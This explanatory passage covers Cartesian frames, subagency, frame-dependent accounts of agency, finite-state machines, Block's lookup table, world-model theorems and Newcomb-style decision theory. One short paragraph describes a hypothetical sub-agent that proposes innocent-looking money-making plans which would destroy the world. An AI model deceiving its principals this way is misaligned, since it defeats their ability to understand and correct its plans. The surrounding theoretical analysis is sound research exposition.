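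The couple's frame is also consistent with a household in which Tom always gives his opinion and Mia ignores it. The table for that household has two copies of each row and collapses in the same way, but Mia's frame is equivalent to the couple's and Tom's choice doesn't affect the outcome. Keeping the duplicate rows wouldn't settle which description is true, because a person living alone might also have duplicates, such as three ways of staying at home. We would still need to know which pair of choices each row stands for.

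So Mia counts as a subagent of the person living alone, although there is no Mia in that house. C ◁ D implies that an agent with D's options *could* have C as a part, but the two frames don't determine whether it does.

This fact can change the outcome. Suppose Mia and Tom would both rather walk, but each has good reason to believe the other will choose home. Mia then expects to stay at home whatever she proposes, so she may as well propose staying, and Tom may as well insist. Neither is making a mistake, given what they believe, but they end up with the option both like less. A person living alone with the same table and the same preferences would go for a walk.

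Philosophers who study group rationality discuss the claim that rational people can form an irrational group, and irrational people a rational one. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help in studying this claim, because a frame gives the group its own options, so we can judge the group's choices by the same standard as a person's. Mia and Tom are an example of rational people forming an irrational group, but only if we keep their separate frames as well as the joint one.

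### Promises that give nothing up

Duplicate options don't affect the subagency relation, because its definition refers to equivalence, but they can affect operations that name particular options. In the table with two ways of lacing boots, if the walker promises never to walk with her left boot laced first, one row disappears but its copy remains. The new table is equivalent to the old one, so she has given up nothing. But if the table is collapsed first, so that "left boot first" stands for both ways of walking, the same promise leaves only "home", and she no longer controls whether she goes out.

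Splitting an agent into parts causes the same problem. If we group the couple's four options by what Tom does, externalise this grouping and merge duplicates, we get Mia's frame. The collapsed table has only two options. Externalising leaves the frame unchanged if they are in one group and gives a bystander if they are in separate groups. Mia's frame is neither of these, so we can't get it by grouping the collapsed table's options.

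Garrabrant's online series avoids this with a second set of definitions, which refer to outcomes instead of options. Committing to a set S of outcomes means keeping exactly those options whose outcomes lie in S in every environment state. Duplicates have the same outcomes, so the commitment keeps all of them or none. Externalising a partition of the outcomes, as we did with Yosef's digits, likewise keeps duplicates in the same group. Garrabrant proves that equivalent frames give equivalent results under these definitions.

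Giving up the options that guarantee S differs from committing to the outcomes outside S, because some rows have entries both in S and outside it. Mia has no option that guarantees a walk, so giving up all such options changes nothing. But if she commits to the outcomes in which they stay at home, only "propose home" remains.

The 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues defines committing and externalising by sets and partitions of options. It also defines their counterparts for the environment, *assuming*, which deletes columns, and *internalising*, which moves a choice from the environment into the agent. The paper claims in passing, without proof, that these operations respect equivalence. Read literally, the claim is wrong, as the promise about boots shows. It is true of the definitions by outcomes, and was probably carried over from them. Allowing only sets and partitions that keep duplicates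 together would also repair it.

The definitions by outcomes cannot capture some commitments and subagents. With the outcomes w1 to w4, the walker cannot express a promise about boots. No partition of these outcomes can produce Mia's frame from the couple's either, although Mia is a subagent of the couple. To separate her from Tom, the outcomes would have to record what each of them wanted.

### Where the agent stops

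We now have frames for a person living alone, for Mia and for Tom, all over the same four outcomes. Transposing any of them gives another frame, in which the bears and the weather are part of the agent. The definition of a frame doesn't single out any of these divisions between agent and environment as correct. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents this as a departure from older models, which assume one particular division.

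The motivation comes from Demski and Garrabrant, who contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller, sees it only on the screen and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Hutter's AIXI is this kind of agent. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

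Because Emmy is part of the world, it is unclear what she controls. Suppose two robots have had the same experiences and run the same program, and each can cooperate or defect. If Emmy thinks of herself as one robot, she has two options, and the other robot's choice belongs in the columns. If she thinks of herself as both robots, the frame has one column, and her two options are that both cooperate or both defect. We can get from the first frame to the second by internalising the other robot's choice, which gives four options, and then committing to the two in which the robots match. The theory relates the two frames precisely, but it has no rule for which one Emmy should use to decide.

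The parts of an agent can also work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would destroy the world to make more. A frame for the whole agent won't necessarily show such a part, for the same reason the couple's collapsed table doesn't show Tom.

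Frames also don't solve one of Emmy's problems. In a simple example, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to, and takes the $5 if it can prove that this is better. With enough time to search, it proves that taking the $10 would lead to $0, so it takes the $5. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, and its conclusion is true only because the agent never takes the $10. In a frame, the modeller enters the correct outcome, $10, in the row for taking the $10, but an agent inside the world would have to work that out for itself. Each frame still separates its agent from its environment as cleanly as Alexei is separated from his game, and the theory makes up for this only by letting us compare many such separations.

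### Is there a fact about what is an agent?

One could accept all these frames as useful descriptions and still think that only some of them contain a real agent. For example, a modeller can write a table in which a rock chooses between blocking a pipe and leaving it open.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that agency depends on how we describe events as well as on the events themselves. When physicists say that a gas heats up if we compress it, they ignore whatever caused us to compress it. On this view, agency consists in ignoring some physical links. Frames fit this view well because they leave out whatever determines the agent's choice.

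Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make:

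- *Boundary.* In an example from Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which we may count as part of the person or not. With a learning algorithm, we can draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and some important quantities, including the best policy, depend on where we draw it.
- *Source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But whether a causal model identifies something as the source of an action depends on which variables we put in the model.
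- *Goal.* Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such cases, we need a principle that tells us which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we ask whether the rule itself ever changes.

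Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a *reference frame*, though they concede that they have no formal definition of one. A reference frame specifies more than a Cartesian frame, which specifies the boundary but includes no goal, and in which the agent is simply assumed to be the source of its own choices.

Abel and colleagues use examples to make a good case that we can't attribute agency without making such choices. They also call the choices arbitrary, which needs a further argument, because two standards for what counts as a goal can both be possible without being equally good. They leave open how to choose a reference frame, but suggest that one candidate principle is how well the frame helps us predict or explain. If that principle favoured one frame over its rivals, agency would still be relative to a frame, but the choice of frame would no longer be arbitrary.

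*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that seems to leave less to the observer. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse on ice can aim left or right, but slips the other way with probability 0.25. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, aiming right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If that 0.9 is changed to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, aiming left now has the 0.7 chance, so the mouse aims left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

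A frame can't express this test. The test requires changing the entries of the table and seeing whether the agent then picks a different row, but a frame has fixed entries and doesn't include the agent's pick. This is why the table for the rock looks as much like a model of an agent as the table for the mouse does.

Kenton and colleagues turn the test into a procedure for inferring, from experiments on a system, which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent. They prove that the procedure is correct under some assumptions, for example that agents always choose optimally and can respond to the experimenter's changes.

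The result depends on which system we test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat works as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. These are different systems and each gets a definite answer, so there is no disagreement about the facts yet.

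The choice of variables is more troublesome. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes, and Abel and colleagues quote them in support. Some learning systems have a "critic" that estimates how good each action would be and an "actor" that uses those estimates to choose actions. If the model has a variable for each part, the procedure identifies two agents with different goals. A coarser model contains only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. They also advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and change, which rules out some models but still leaves more than one.

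Both sides agree that we have to choose a description before we can look for agents, but they differ over how much is left to settle afterwards. According to Kenton and colleagues, an experiment can then show that a proposed agent isn't one. On Abel and colleagues' view, we still have to decide what counts as a goal and as adaptation, and Kenton and colleagues' test is itself one such decision. The test seems a good choice, because it separates the mouse from the rock for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

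*A Matter of Time* (2026) bases its answer on how organisms are physically organised. It counts a system as autonomous if the system internally regenerates the constraints that make it what it is, while taking in material from outside. To be an agent, the system must also anticipate what is coming and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. If this is right, the fact that a cell keeps rebuilding its own membrane is a reason to draw the boundary at the membrane. However, applying the theory still requires us to state the scale at which we are looking, and its implications for a football team or a corporation are less clear.

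Experiments can provide information that a table of outcomes lacks. Suppose we offer Tom a reward for each walk and see whether he stops insisting on home, then do the same with Mia. If the two want different things and the model has a separate variable for each person's choice, the procedure of Kenton and colleagues should find two agents where the collapsed table could represent only one. If they share a goal, the procedure would assign both choices to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues report this result for a human and a robot that share a goal, and they consider it an error that they hope to fix.

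## Same behaviour, different mechanism

The walker who reads the ranger's notice and the walker who looks for tracks share a row in a table that leaves out how each decides what to do. To see how much is missing, we need to model the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

### Machines with finitely many states

A simple model is a machine with a finite set of internal states, one of which is the start state. At each step, a machine in state q receives an observation o, emits the action act(q, o), and moves to the state next(q, o). Computer scientists call this a *Mealy machine*, and *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* treats it as a very simple agent whose state is its memory.

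For example, this machine receives 0s and 1s and emits 1 whenever it has received an odd number of 1s so far:

| | receives 0 | receives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **even** | emits 0, stays in "even" | emits 1, moves to "odd" |
| **odd** | emits 1, stays in "odd" | emits 0, moves to "even" |

It starts in "even", so if it receives 1, 0, 1, 1, it emits 1, 1, 0, 1.

A machine's *behaviour* is the function that maps each sequence of observations to the machine's sequence of actions in response. Two machines are *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same behaviour, whatever their internal states. A behaviour contains slightly less information than a policy, because it doesn't specify actions for histories that the machine's own earlier actions rule out. If we list policies in a table whose outcomes record everything that happened, and merge the policies whose outcomes are all the same, each remaining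 entry corresponds to one behaviour.

*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* also proves which behaviours these machines can have. There must be one action for each observation, and later observations can't change earlier actions. The possible histories must fall into finitely many classes, where two histories are in the same class if every continuation leads to the same further actions. The parity machine has two classes, one for each state. A machine that reads a binary number digit by digit and reports its remainder on division by 3 needs three classes, one for each remainder. But no finite machine can emit 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is a perfect square, because the gaps between squares keep growing and the machine would need more and more memory.

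### The smallest machine for a behaviour

Suppose another machine reports the same parity but counts the 1s in a cycle of four, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3. It emits 1 when it enters state 1 or 3. For any sequence of inputs, it produces the same actions starting from state 0 as from state 2, so these two states are *indistinguishable*, and so are 1 and 3. Merging both pairs gives the two-state machine.

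In general, if we delete the states a machine can never reach and merge the indistinguishable ones, we get a machine with the same behaviour and the fewest possible states. Any two smallest machines with the same behaviour are identical apart from the names of their states, so each behaviour has a unique smallest machine. The University of Scranton's *CMPS 260/364 (Theory of Computation)* notes give the same result for machines that only accept or reject a sequence. Similarly, a class of outcome-equivalent frames has a unique frame without duplicates.

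The state of any machine with this behaviour determines which state the smallest machine would be in. If the behaviour requires different actions when the same continuation follows two different histories, the machine must be in different states after those histories, because from the same state it would respond to the continuation in the same way. For example, any machine that behaves like the parity machine must store whether the number of 1s is odd, but it can store this in many ways and store other things as well.

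### How long a test has to be

Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* studies what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs, without opening it. It shows that if two machines with m and n states behave differently, some sequence of at most m + n − 1 observations will reveal the difference.

To see why, we can group the states of both machines so that two states share a group if they emit the same action for every observation. We then split any group in which some observation takes two members to different groups, and repeat. After k rounds, counting the first grouping as one, two states are in the same group exactly when no test of k observations distinguishes them. If the first round leaves a single group, all the states behave alike. Otherwise there are at least two groups, and each later round either adds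 at least one or changes nothing, in which case we can stop. There can be at most m + n groups, so the splitting ends by round m + n − 1.

Trying every sequence of three observations is therefore enough to compare two machines with two states each. But the experimenter has to know how large the machines can be. Suppose we write down the parity machine's answers to every sequence of up to 10 binary inputs, which takes a table of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. A second machine looks up its answers in this table and always emits 0 once the table runs out. It matches the parity machine for the first ten inputs but can differ from the eleventh onwards. Testing sequences of up to 20 inputs would reveal the difference, but not if the table had 2,097,150 entries, enough to cover all of those sequences. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there are machines with different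 behaviour that would have given the same results.

We can also write the machine with 2,046 entries as a Mealy machine. It needs a state for each of the 1,023 sequences of fewer than ten inputs, including the empty one, and another for when the table has run out. Most of these states are indistinguishable from others, because the remaining answers depend only on how many inputs there have been and whether the number of 1s is odd. Merging them leaves 20 states, compared with two for the parity machine. The extra states keep track of how many inputs are left before the table runs out.

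Whether the two machines count as the same therefore depends on the environment class. They count as the same if every environment in the class ends after ten observations, but their outcomes can differ in an environment that lasts for eleven.

Testing a machine also changes its state, which can destroy the information we were looking for. Suppose we don't know which state this machine starts in:

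| | receives x | receives y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | emits 0, stays in A | emits 1, stays in A |
| **B** | emits 0, moves to A | emits 0, stays in B |
| **C** | emits 1, stays in C | emits 0, moves to B |

We can tell any two of the states apart with a single input. But if we first input x and the machine emits 0, it is now in A whether it started in A or B. If we first input y and it emits 0, it is now in B whether it started in B or C. So no experiment on one copy is sure to reveal the starting state, though two copies that start in the same state would be enough. Moore gave a similar example and compared it to the uncertainty principle in physics.

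### Programs without a fixed memory

Ordinary programs have no fixed limit on their memory, so Moore's bound doesn't apply to them. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of bubblesort and quicksort, which sort every list into the same order by different steps. We can prove that these two are equivalent, but there is no general method for deciding whether any two programs are equivalent.

Suppose we want to know whether any given program P ever stops. We can write a program Q that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. We can also write a program Z that outputs 0 for every number. Q and Z are equivalent exactly when P never stops. With a general test for equivalence, we could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can do that.

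If two programs that always produce an output differ, trying inputs one after another will eventually show it. Until a difference appears, though, we may not know whether to keep looking. A real computer has a finite memory, so Moore's bound applies to it in principle. But a memory of only 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so the bound is of no practical use.

### Same answers, different thinking

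Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether behaviour is enough for having a mind. Behaviourists hold that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. *Functionalism*, which Hilary Putnam helped to develop in the 1960s, defines a mental state by its role. Pain, for instance, is the state that typically results from injury, leads to distress and a wish for it to stop, and makes people cry out. Putnam explained the idea with machines like the ones above, whose states we can describe entirely by how they relate to inputs, outputs and each other.

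Functionalists think that things made of very different materials can have the same mental states, but only if their internal states are related in the right way. Two machines with the same behaviour can therefore still differ in what matters to a functionalist. The parity machine and the machine with the table have different internal organisations even if nobody ever uses them for more than ten steps.

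Zenon Pylyshyn drew a similar distinction for theories of human thought in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A program is *weakly equivalent* to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is *strongly equivalent* if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn thought psychology should aim for strong equivalence, and he discussed how long people take as one kind of evidence for it. For example, summing the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 should take much longer than summing those from 1 to 100 if a person adds them one at a time, but only slightly longer if the person uses the formula n(n + 1)/2.

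If we included the time taken in the outcomes, the two methods would have different rows. Adding more such detail brings sameness of outcomes closer to strong equivalence. But matching outcomes still wouldn't guarantee strong equivalence, because a machine could use the formula and then wait as long as adding the numbers would have taken.

### Block's machine

Ned Block gave the best-known argument against behavioural accounts of intelligence, which hold that being intelligent means being able to respond sensibly in any conversation, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines that programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store the list in a machine. Whenever a person types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It will always respond sensibly, but Block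 thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster, because it only looks up answers that the programmers thought of.

Block accepts that nobody could build such a machine. Even if there were only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation in which the person speaks 20 times could go in 10⁶⁰ ways. But he is arguing about what intelligence is, and he thinks it is enough for this purpose that the machine is conceivable.

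Stuart Shieber built on the reply about size in 2007, proposing that a sensible conversation is good evidence of intelligence if we can assume that the machine is small enough to fit in the universe. A long enough conversation then rules out a lookup table, much as Moore's bound lets us distinguish machines of limited size. This is a good defence of using conversation as a test, but Block can accept it, because if we have to add a condition about the machine's size, being intelligent involves more than responding sensibly.

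Others reply that plenty of intelligence is involved, that of the programmers. Block agrees, and says this is why the machine itself doesn't need any. The case resembles the thermostat in *Discovering Agents*, which counted as an agent only together with its design process.

One can also argue that the machine is intelligent and only seems stupid because we know how it works, since a brain also consists of parts that do simple things. Block replies that he objects to this particular process, in which the machine never works anything out, and not to mechanical processes in general. This seems right about the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", though someone who cares only about getting good answers has no reason to prefer a machine that works them out.

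In a 1978 paper, Block imagined the people of China using radios to reproduce the functional organisation of a human mind for an hour, and doubted that the country as a whole would feel anything. If he is right, even the same functional organisation doesn't guarantee the same experience.

None of this affects what an agent can ensure, control or observe in Garrabrant's sense, because those definitions refer only to rows and their outcomes. Replacing a thoughtful chess player with a lookup table that makes the same moves leaves every game unchanged. So one can agree with Block about intelligence and still count the player and the table as the same option.

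However, the player and the table can differ on Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts its policy when the effects of its actions change. If the rules of chess change and both receive this as an ordinary observation during the game, they still respond alike, because the table has an entry for that observation. If neither receives such an observation but both can prepare again before the game, the player may adopt a new policy while the table stays the same. Agency in this sense depends on how a policy came about, which a row doesn't record.

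### Does success require a certain structure?

Behaviour might narrow down the possible mechanisms even if it doesn't determine which one a system uses. Garrabrant has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and John Wentworth took up the question in 2022. Researchers now call it the *agent structure problem*. A system with agent-like architecture usually has, roughly, a model of the world, something that represents its values, and a process that uses both to choose actions.

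One way to make the question precise is to run many programs in a varied class of environments, keep the ones that do well, and ask what they have in common. If the environments are too easy, the successful programs may have little in common. For example, a program that always follows the left-hand wall will find its way out of any maze without loops. For any successful program and any fixed length of time, a look-up table could do equally well.

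We could exclude lookup tables by limiting program length, because the number of entries in a table grows exponentially with the number of observations. We could also require success in environments that last longer than the table does. Defining how agent-like the structure of the remaining programs is would be harder, and we need that definition before we can state a theorem.

### What a capable policy reveals about its environment

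Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about one part of this structure, the world model. By a world model they mean an estimate, for every pair of states s and s′ and every action a, of the probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. They make the following assumptions:

- *Environment.* It has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. There are at least two actions.
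- *Goals.* A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the maximum *depth*.
- *Agent.* It has a deterministic policy that gives an action for each history and goal. For every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

If n is greater than 1, the policy then determines an estimate of each probability P whose error is at most

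√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of n = 101 and at most about 0.007 at n = 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3. We ask the robot either to press a green button and then open the door with at most r of its next ten pushes, or to press a red button and then open it with more than r. An optimal robot chooses whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. The probability that at most two pushes succeed is 0.38, so for r = 2 it presses red. The probability that at most three succeed is 0.65, so for r = 3 it presses green. We can infer from this switch that a push works about three times in ten. A robot that isn't quite optimal may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. We can recover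 the whole model by repeating this for every state and action.

This procedure uses only the policy, so it would give the same result for a look-up table with the same policy. The theorem shows that a policy this good must contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues emphasise that it holds whatever the agent's architecture, and that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Similarly, one can work out the rhythm of the Moon from a printed tide table, though nothing in the table simulates the Moon. Since behaviourally equivalent agents yield the same model, the theorem can't be used to determine which of them has an agent-like architecture.

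The theorem is still a substantial result. Richens and colleagues contrast it with the earlier "good regulator theorem", which counts any deterministic policy as a model, even one that takes the same action in every state. If a neural network meets their conditions, the information has to be somewhere in its internal activity, which produces the policy. Combined with a limit on size, the theorem might also have implications for structure, since a lookup table would need an entry for every history and goal. The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026).

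The result also depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about what happens immediately after its first action, we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its policy. To open a door at the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to open it, without knowing how likely.

The assumption that the agent is competent at every goal is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 it fails the condition at some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore assess each transition separately, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, their bound on the error is about 0.03. Unlike the bound of Richens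 and colleagues, it doesn't approach 0 as n grows, and with these values of P and δ it stays above 0.026. Their procedure for certifying a transition also takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check the agent's model only where we already know that probability.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents that do not meet the condition, in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may often be enough, though the evidence comes from one small kind of environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves results for average performance and concludes that the internal structure an agent needs depends on the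 tasks used to test it.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments the agent can't fully see, provided that δ is below 1/2. The theorem holds even if all states look the same to the agent. In the goals Cifuentes uses, only the first action requires judgement. The agent can then move at random until it succeeds or fails, without being able to tell which. Its first choice reveals the probabilities because the goals refer to the real states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without any information about the underlying states.

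### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what we can infer from an AI system's behaviour in one environment about its behaviour in another. They assume the system acts as if it maximised expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. An observer sees these effects too, but doesn't know which causal model the system has.

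In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Patients' blood pressure has two possible levels and may affect whether they recover. There are two causal models that agree about everything the observer can see, including that the first treatment helps two patients in five and the second three in five. Now suppose that all patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of the two levels. The models then make different predictions:

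| | first treatment | second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **first model** | 1 in 5 recover | 4 in 5 recover |
| **second model** | 4 in 5 recover | 2 in 5 recover |

An AI with either model chooses the second treatment in the original environment. Once patients take the drug, an AI with the first model still chooses that treatment, but one with the second model switches.

Of every five patients, two already have the blood pressure that the drug produces, so the drug doesn't change it. Both recover with the second treatment and one recovers with the first, which gives the second treatment an advantage of 1/5 of all patients. The data don't show how the other three would respond with their blood pressure changed. In the best case for the second treatment, all three would recover with it and none with the first, and in the worst case it would be the other way round. The second treatment's advantage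 can therefore be anything from 1/5 − 3/5 = −2/5 to 1/5 + 3/5 = 4/5, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one decision after an intervention like this. The condition is easier to meet if the value the intervention imposes was already common. Observing the system in several environments also helps. But if the system learns that part of the environment has changed, and neither it nor the observer has any information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is from the original environment.

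This is consistent with the theorem that a capable agent's policy reveals a world model, because Richens and colleagues consider many goals in one environment, while Bellot and colleagues consider one measure of success and a change of environment. As Richens and colleagues point out, the probability of each transition isn't enough to determine how variables within the same state affect each other. An agent can achieve every goal in its original environment without this causal knowledge, but may need it when the environment changes.

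The two medical AIs are duplicates in a table that covers only the original environment, but adding a column for the second drug separates them. The two walkers were separated in the same way when rain washed away the tracks. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore still has a reason to care about mechanism, because it can show what a system would do in untested environments. *Behavior versus structure* gives this as a reason to study the structure of AI systems. Similarly, the parity table matches the two-state machine on ten inputs, but anyone who opens the table can see that it has no entries beyond those ten.

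## Environments that respond to more than behaviour

Moore's experimenter learns about a machine only by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. Some environments can use other information about an agent. For example, a chess player may have studied an opponent's old games, and a computer that runs a program can also read its code. Two agents that always act alike can get different outcomes in such environments.

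### Three classes of environment

Suppose every agent is a deterministic program. An environment e gives an outcome e(p) for each program p. Two programs p and q are *equivalent over* an environment class K if e(p) = e(q) for every e in K. Three classes are useful here:

- *Environments that respond to actions.* The outcome depends only on what the program does in the course of events.
- *Environments that respond to policies.* The outcome can also depend on what the program would do after histories that never occur.
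- *Environments that respond to text.* The outcome can depend on anything in the program's code, including its comments.

Each class contains the one listed before it, because a program's text determines its policy, and its policy determines what it does in any given course of events.

A larger class of environments separates every pair of programs that a smaller class within it separates, and possibly more. Suppose K is contained in L, and p and q are equivalent over L. Any environment e in K is also in L, so e(p) = e(q), and p and q are equivalent over K as well. If we list the programs as rows and the environments as columns, adding columns can't make two different rows identical.

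Here, each enlargement of the class of environments separates more policies. The walker's two policies both keep her at home, and differ only in whether she would go left to the lake or right to the wood if she went out. No environment that responds only to actions can separate them, because she stays at home under both. But suppose a friend can predict which way she would go, and leaves a cake at her door only if she would choose the lake. She then gets a cake under only one of the policies, so this environment separates them.

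Two programs with the same policy can have different outcomes. Suppose two programs report whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and their code is identical except that one begins with a comment naming its author. A judge pays £10 if a program's first line is a comment and nothing otherwise. The programs give the same answer to every input, but only the one with the comment earns £10.

If we allow every environment that responds to a program's text, no two different programs are equivalent, because for any program there is an environment that rewards only that exact text. Recording the chosen option in every outcome likewise reduced outcome equivalence between frames to identity. The claim that two programs are "the same in all environments" is therefore incomplete until we say which environments we mean.

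### Two tables for Newcomb's problem

The best-known environment that responds to more than an agent's actions is the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor, who has already left, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

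If the columns say what is in the opaque box, the table looks like this:

| | full | empty |
|---|---|---|
| **take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. But if the predictor is perfect, the box is never empty for an agent who takes one box and never full for an agent who takes both. We could then use a table with a single column:

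| | perfect predictor |
|---|---|
| **take one box** | $1,000,000 |
| **take both boxes** | $1,000 |

Now taking one box is better by $999,000. The two frames aren't outcome equivalent, because $0 and $1,001,000 appear only in the larger one. There is no morphism between them in either direction, so neither agent is at least as strong as the other in Garrabrant's sense. The agent controls whether the opaque box is full in the smaller frame, but she can't ensure that it is full in the larger one.

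We can get from the larger frame to the smaller one in the same way as with Emmy's two robots, by internalising the prediction and then committing to the options in which it is correct. As in that case, the theory of frames doesn't determine whether we should take this step. The two sides of the dispute over Newcomb's problem agree on the arithmetic in each table but disagree about which table describes the agent's choice.

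The same disagreement arises when the predictor can make mistakes. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, and let the columns say whether she is right:

| | right (99%) | wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| **take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This table contains the same four amounts as the one with "full" and "empty", but it isn't equivalent. $1,000,000 now shares a column with $1,000 instead of $1,001,000, so neither option is better in both columns. Taking one box has the higher expected value. Someone who favours taking both boxes will object that these are the wrong columns, because the prediction is already fixed and the agent's choice determines whether it is right. On this view, an environment state has to be something the agent's choice doesn't affect, and only "full" and "empty" qualify.

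### What three decision theories advise

*Causal decision theory* supports this objection. Under this theory, an agent evaluates an action by supposing that the action and its effects change while everything else stays the same. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this, so the theorist usually gets $1,000.

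*Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the action. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, which also recommends one box but for a different reason. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the agent asks what would happen if that function had a different output. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators. If both work properly, both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so when the agent supposes that her decision function outputs "take both", she has to suppose that the model does too, and hence that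 the box is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. Functional decision theory gives the same values here as evidential decision theory, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

The two theories differ on correlations that don't involve a prediction. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer with probability 0.99, and others with probability 0.01. Suppose also that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. An agent who smokes then avoids cancer with probability 0.206, so smoking is worth $207,000, including the $1,000 for smoking itself. An agent who doesn't smoke avoids cancer with probability 0.794, so refraining is worth $794,000.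 Under evidential decision theory, in its standard form, she should not smoke. Under functional decision theory, as under causal decision theory, she should smoke, because the lesion doesn't model her decision and would be present or absent whatever she decided.

Functional decision theory gives a different answer from both causal and evidential decision theory in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is in the city, paying only costs him money, so causal and evidential decision theory both imply that he shouldn't pay. If he knows he won't pay, he can't honestly promise to, and the driver will probably leave him behind.

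Suppose being left behind costs $1,000,000 and the driver errs 1% of the time under either policy. A policy of paying then costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 in expectation, and a policy of not paying costs $990,000. Functional decision theory recommends paying. The driver is an environment that responds to policies, because whether he leaves the man in the desert depends on what the man would do in the city, even if the man never gets there.

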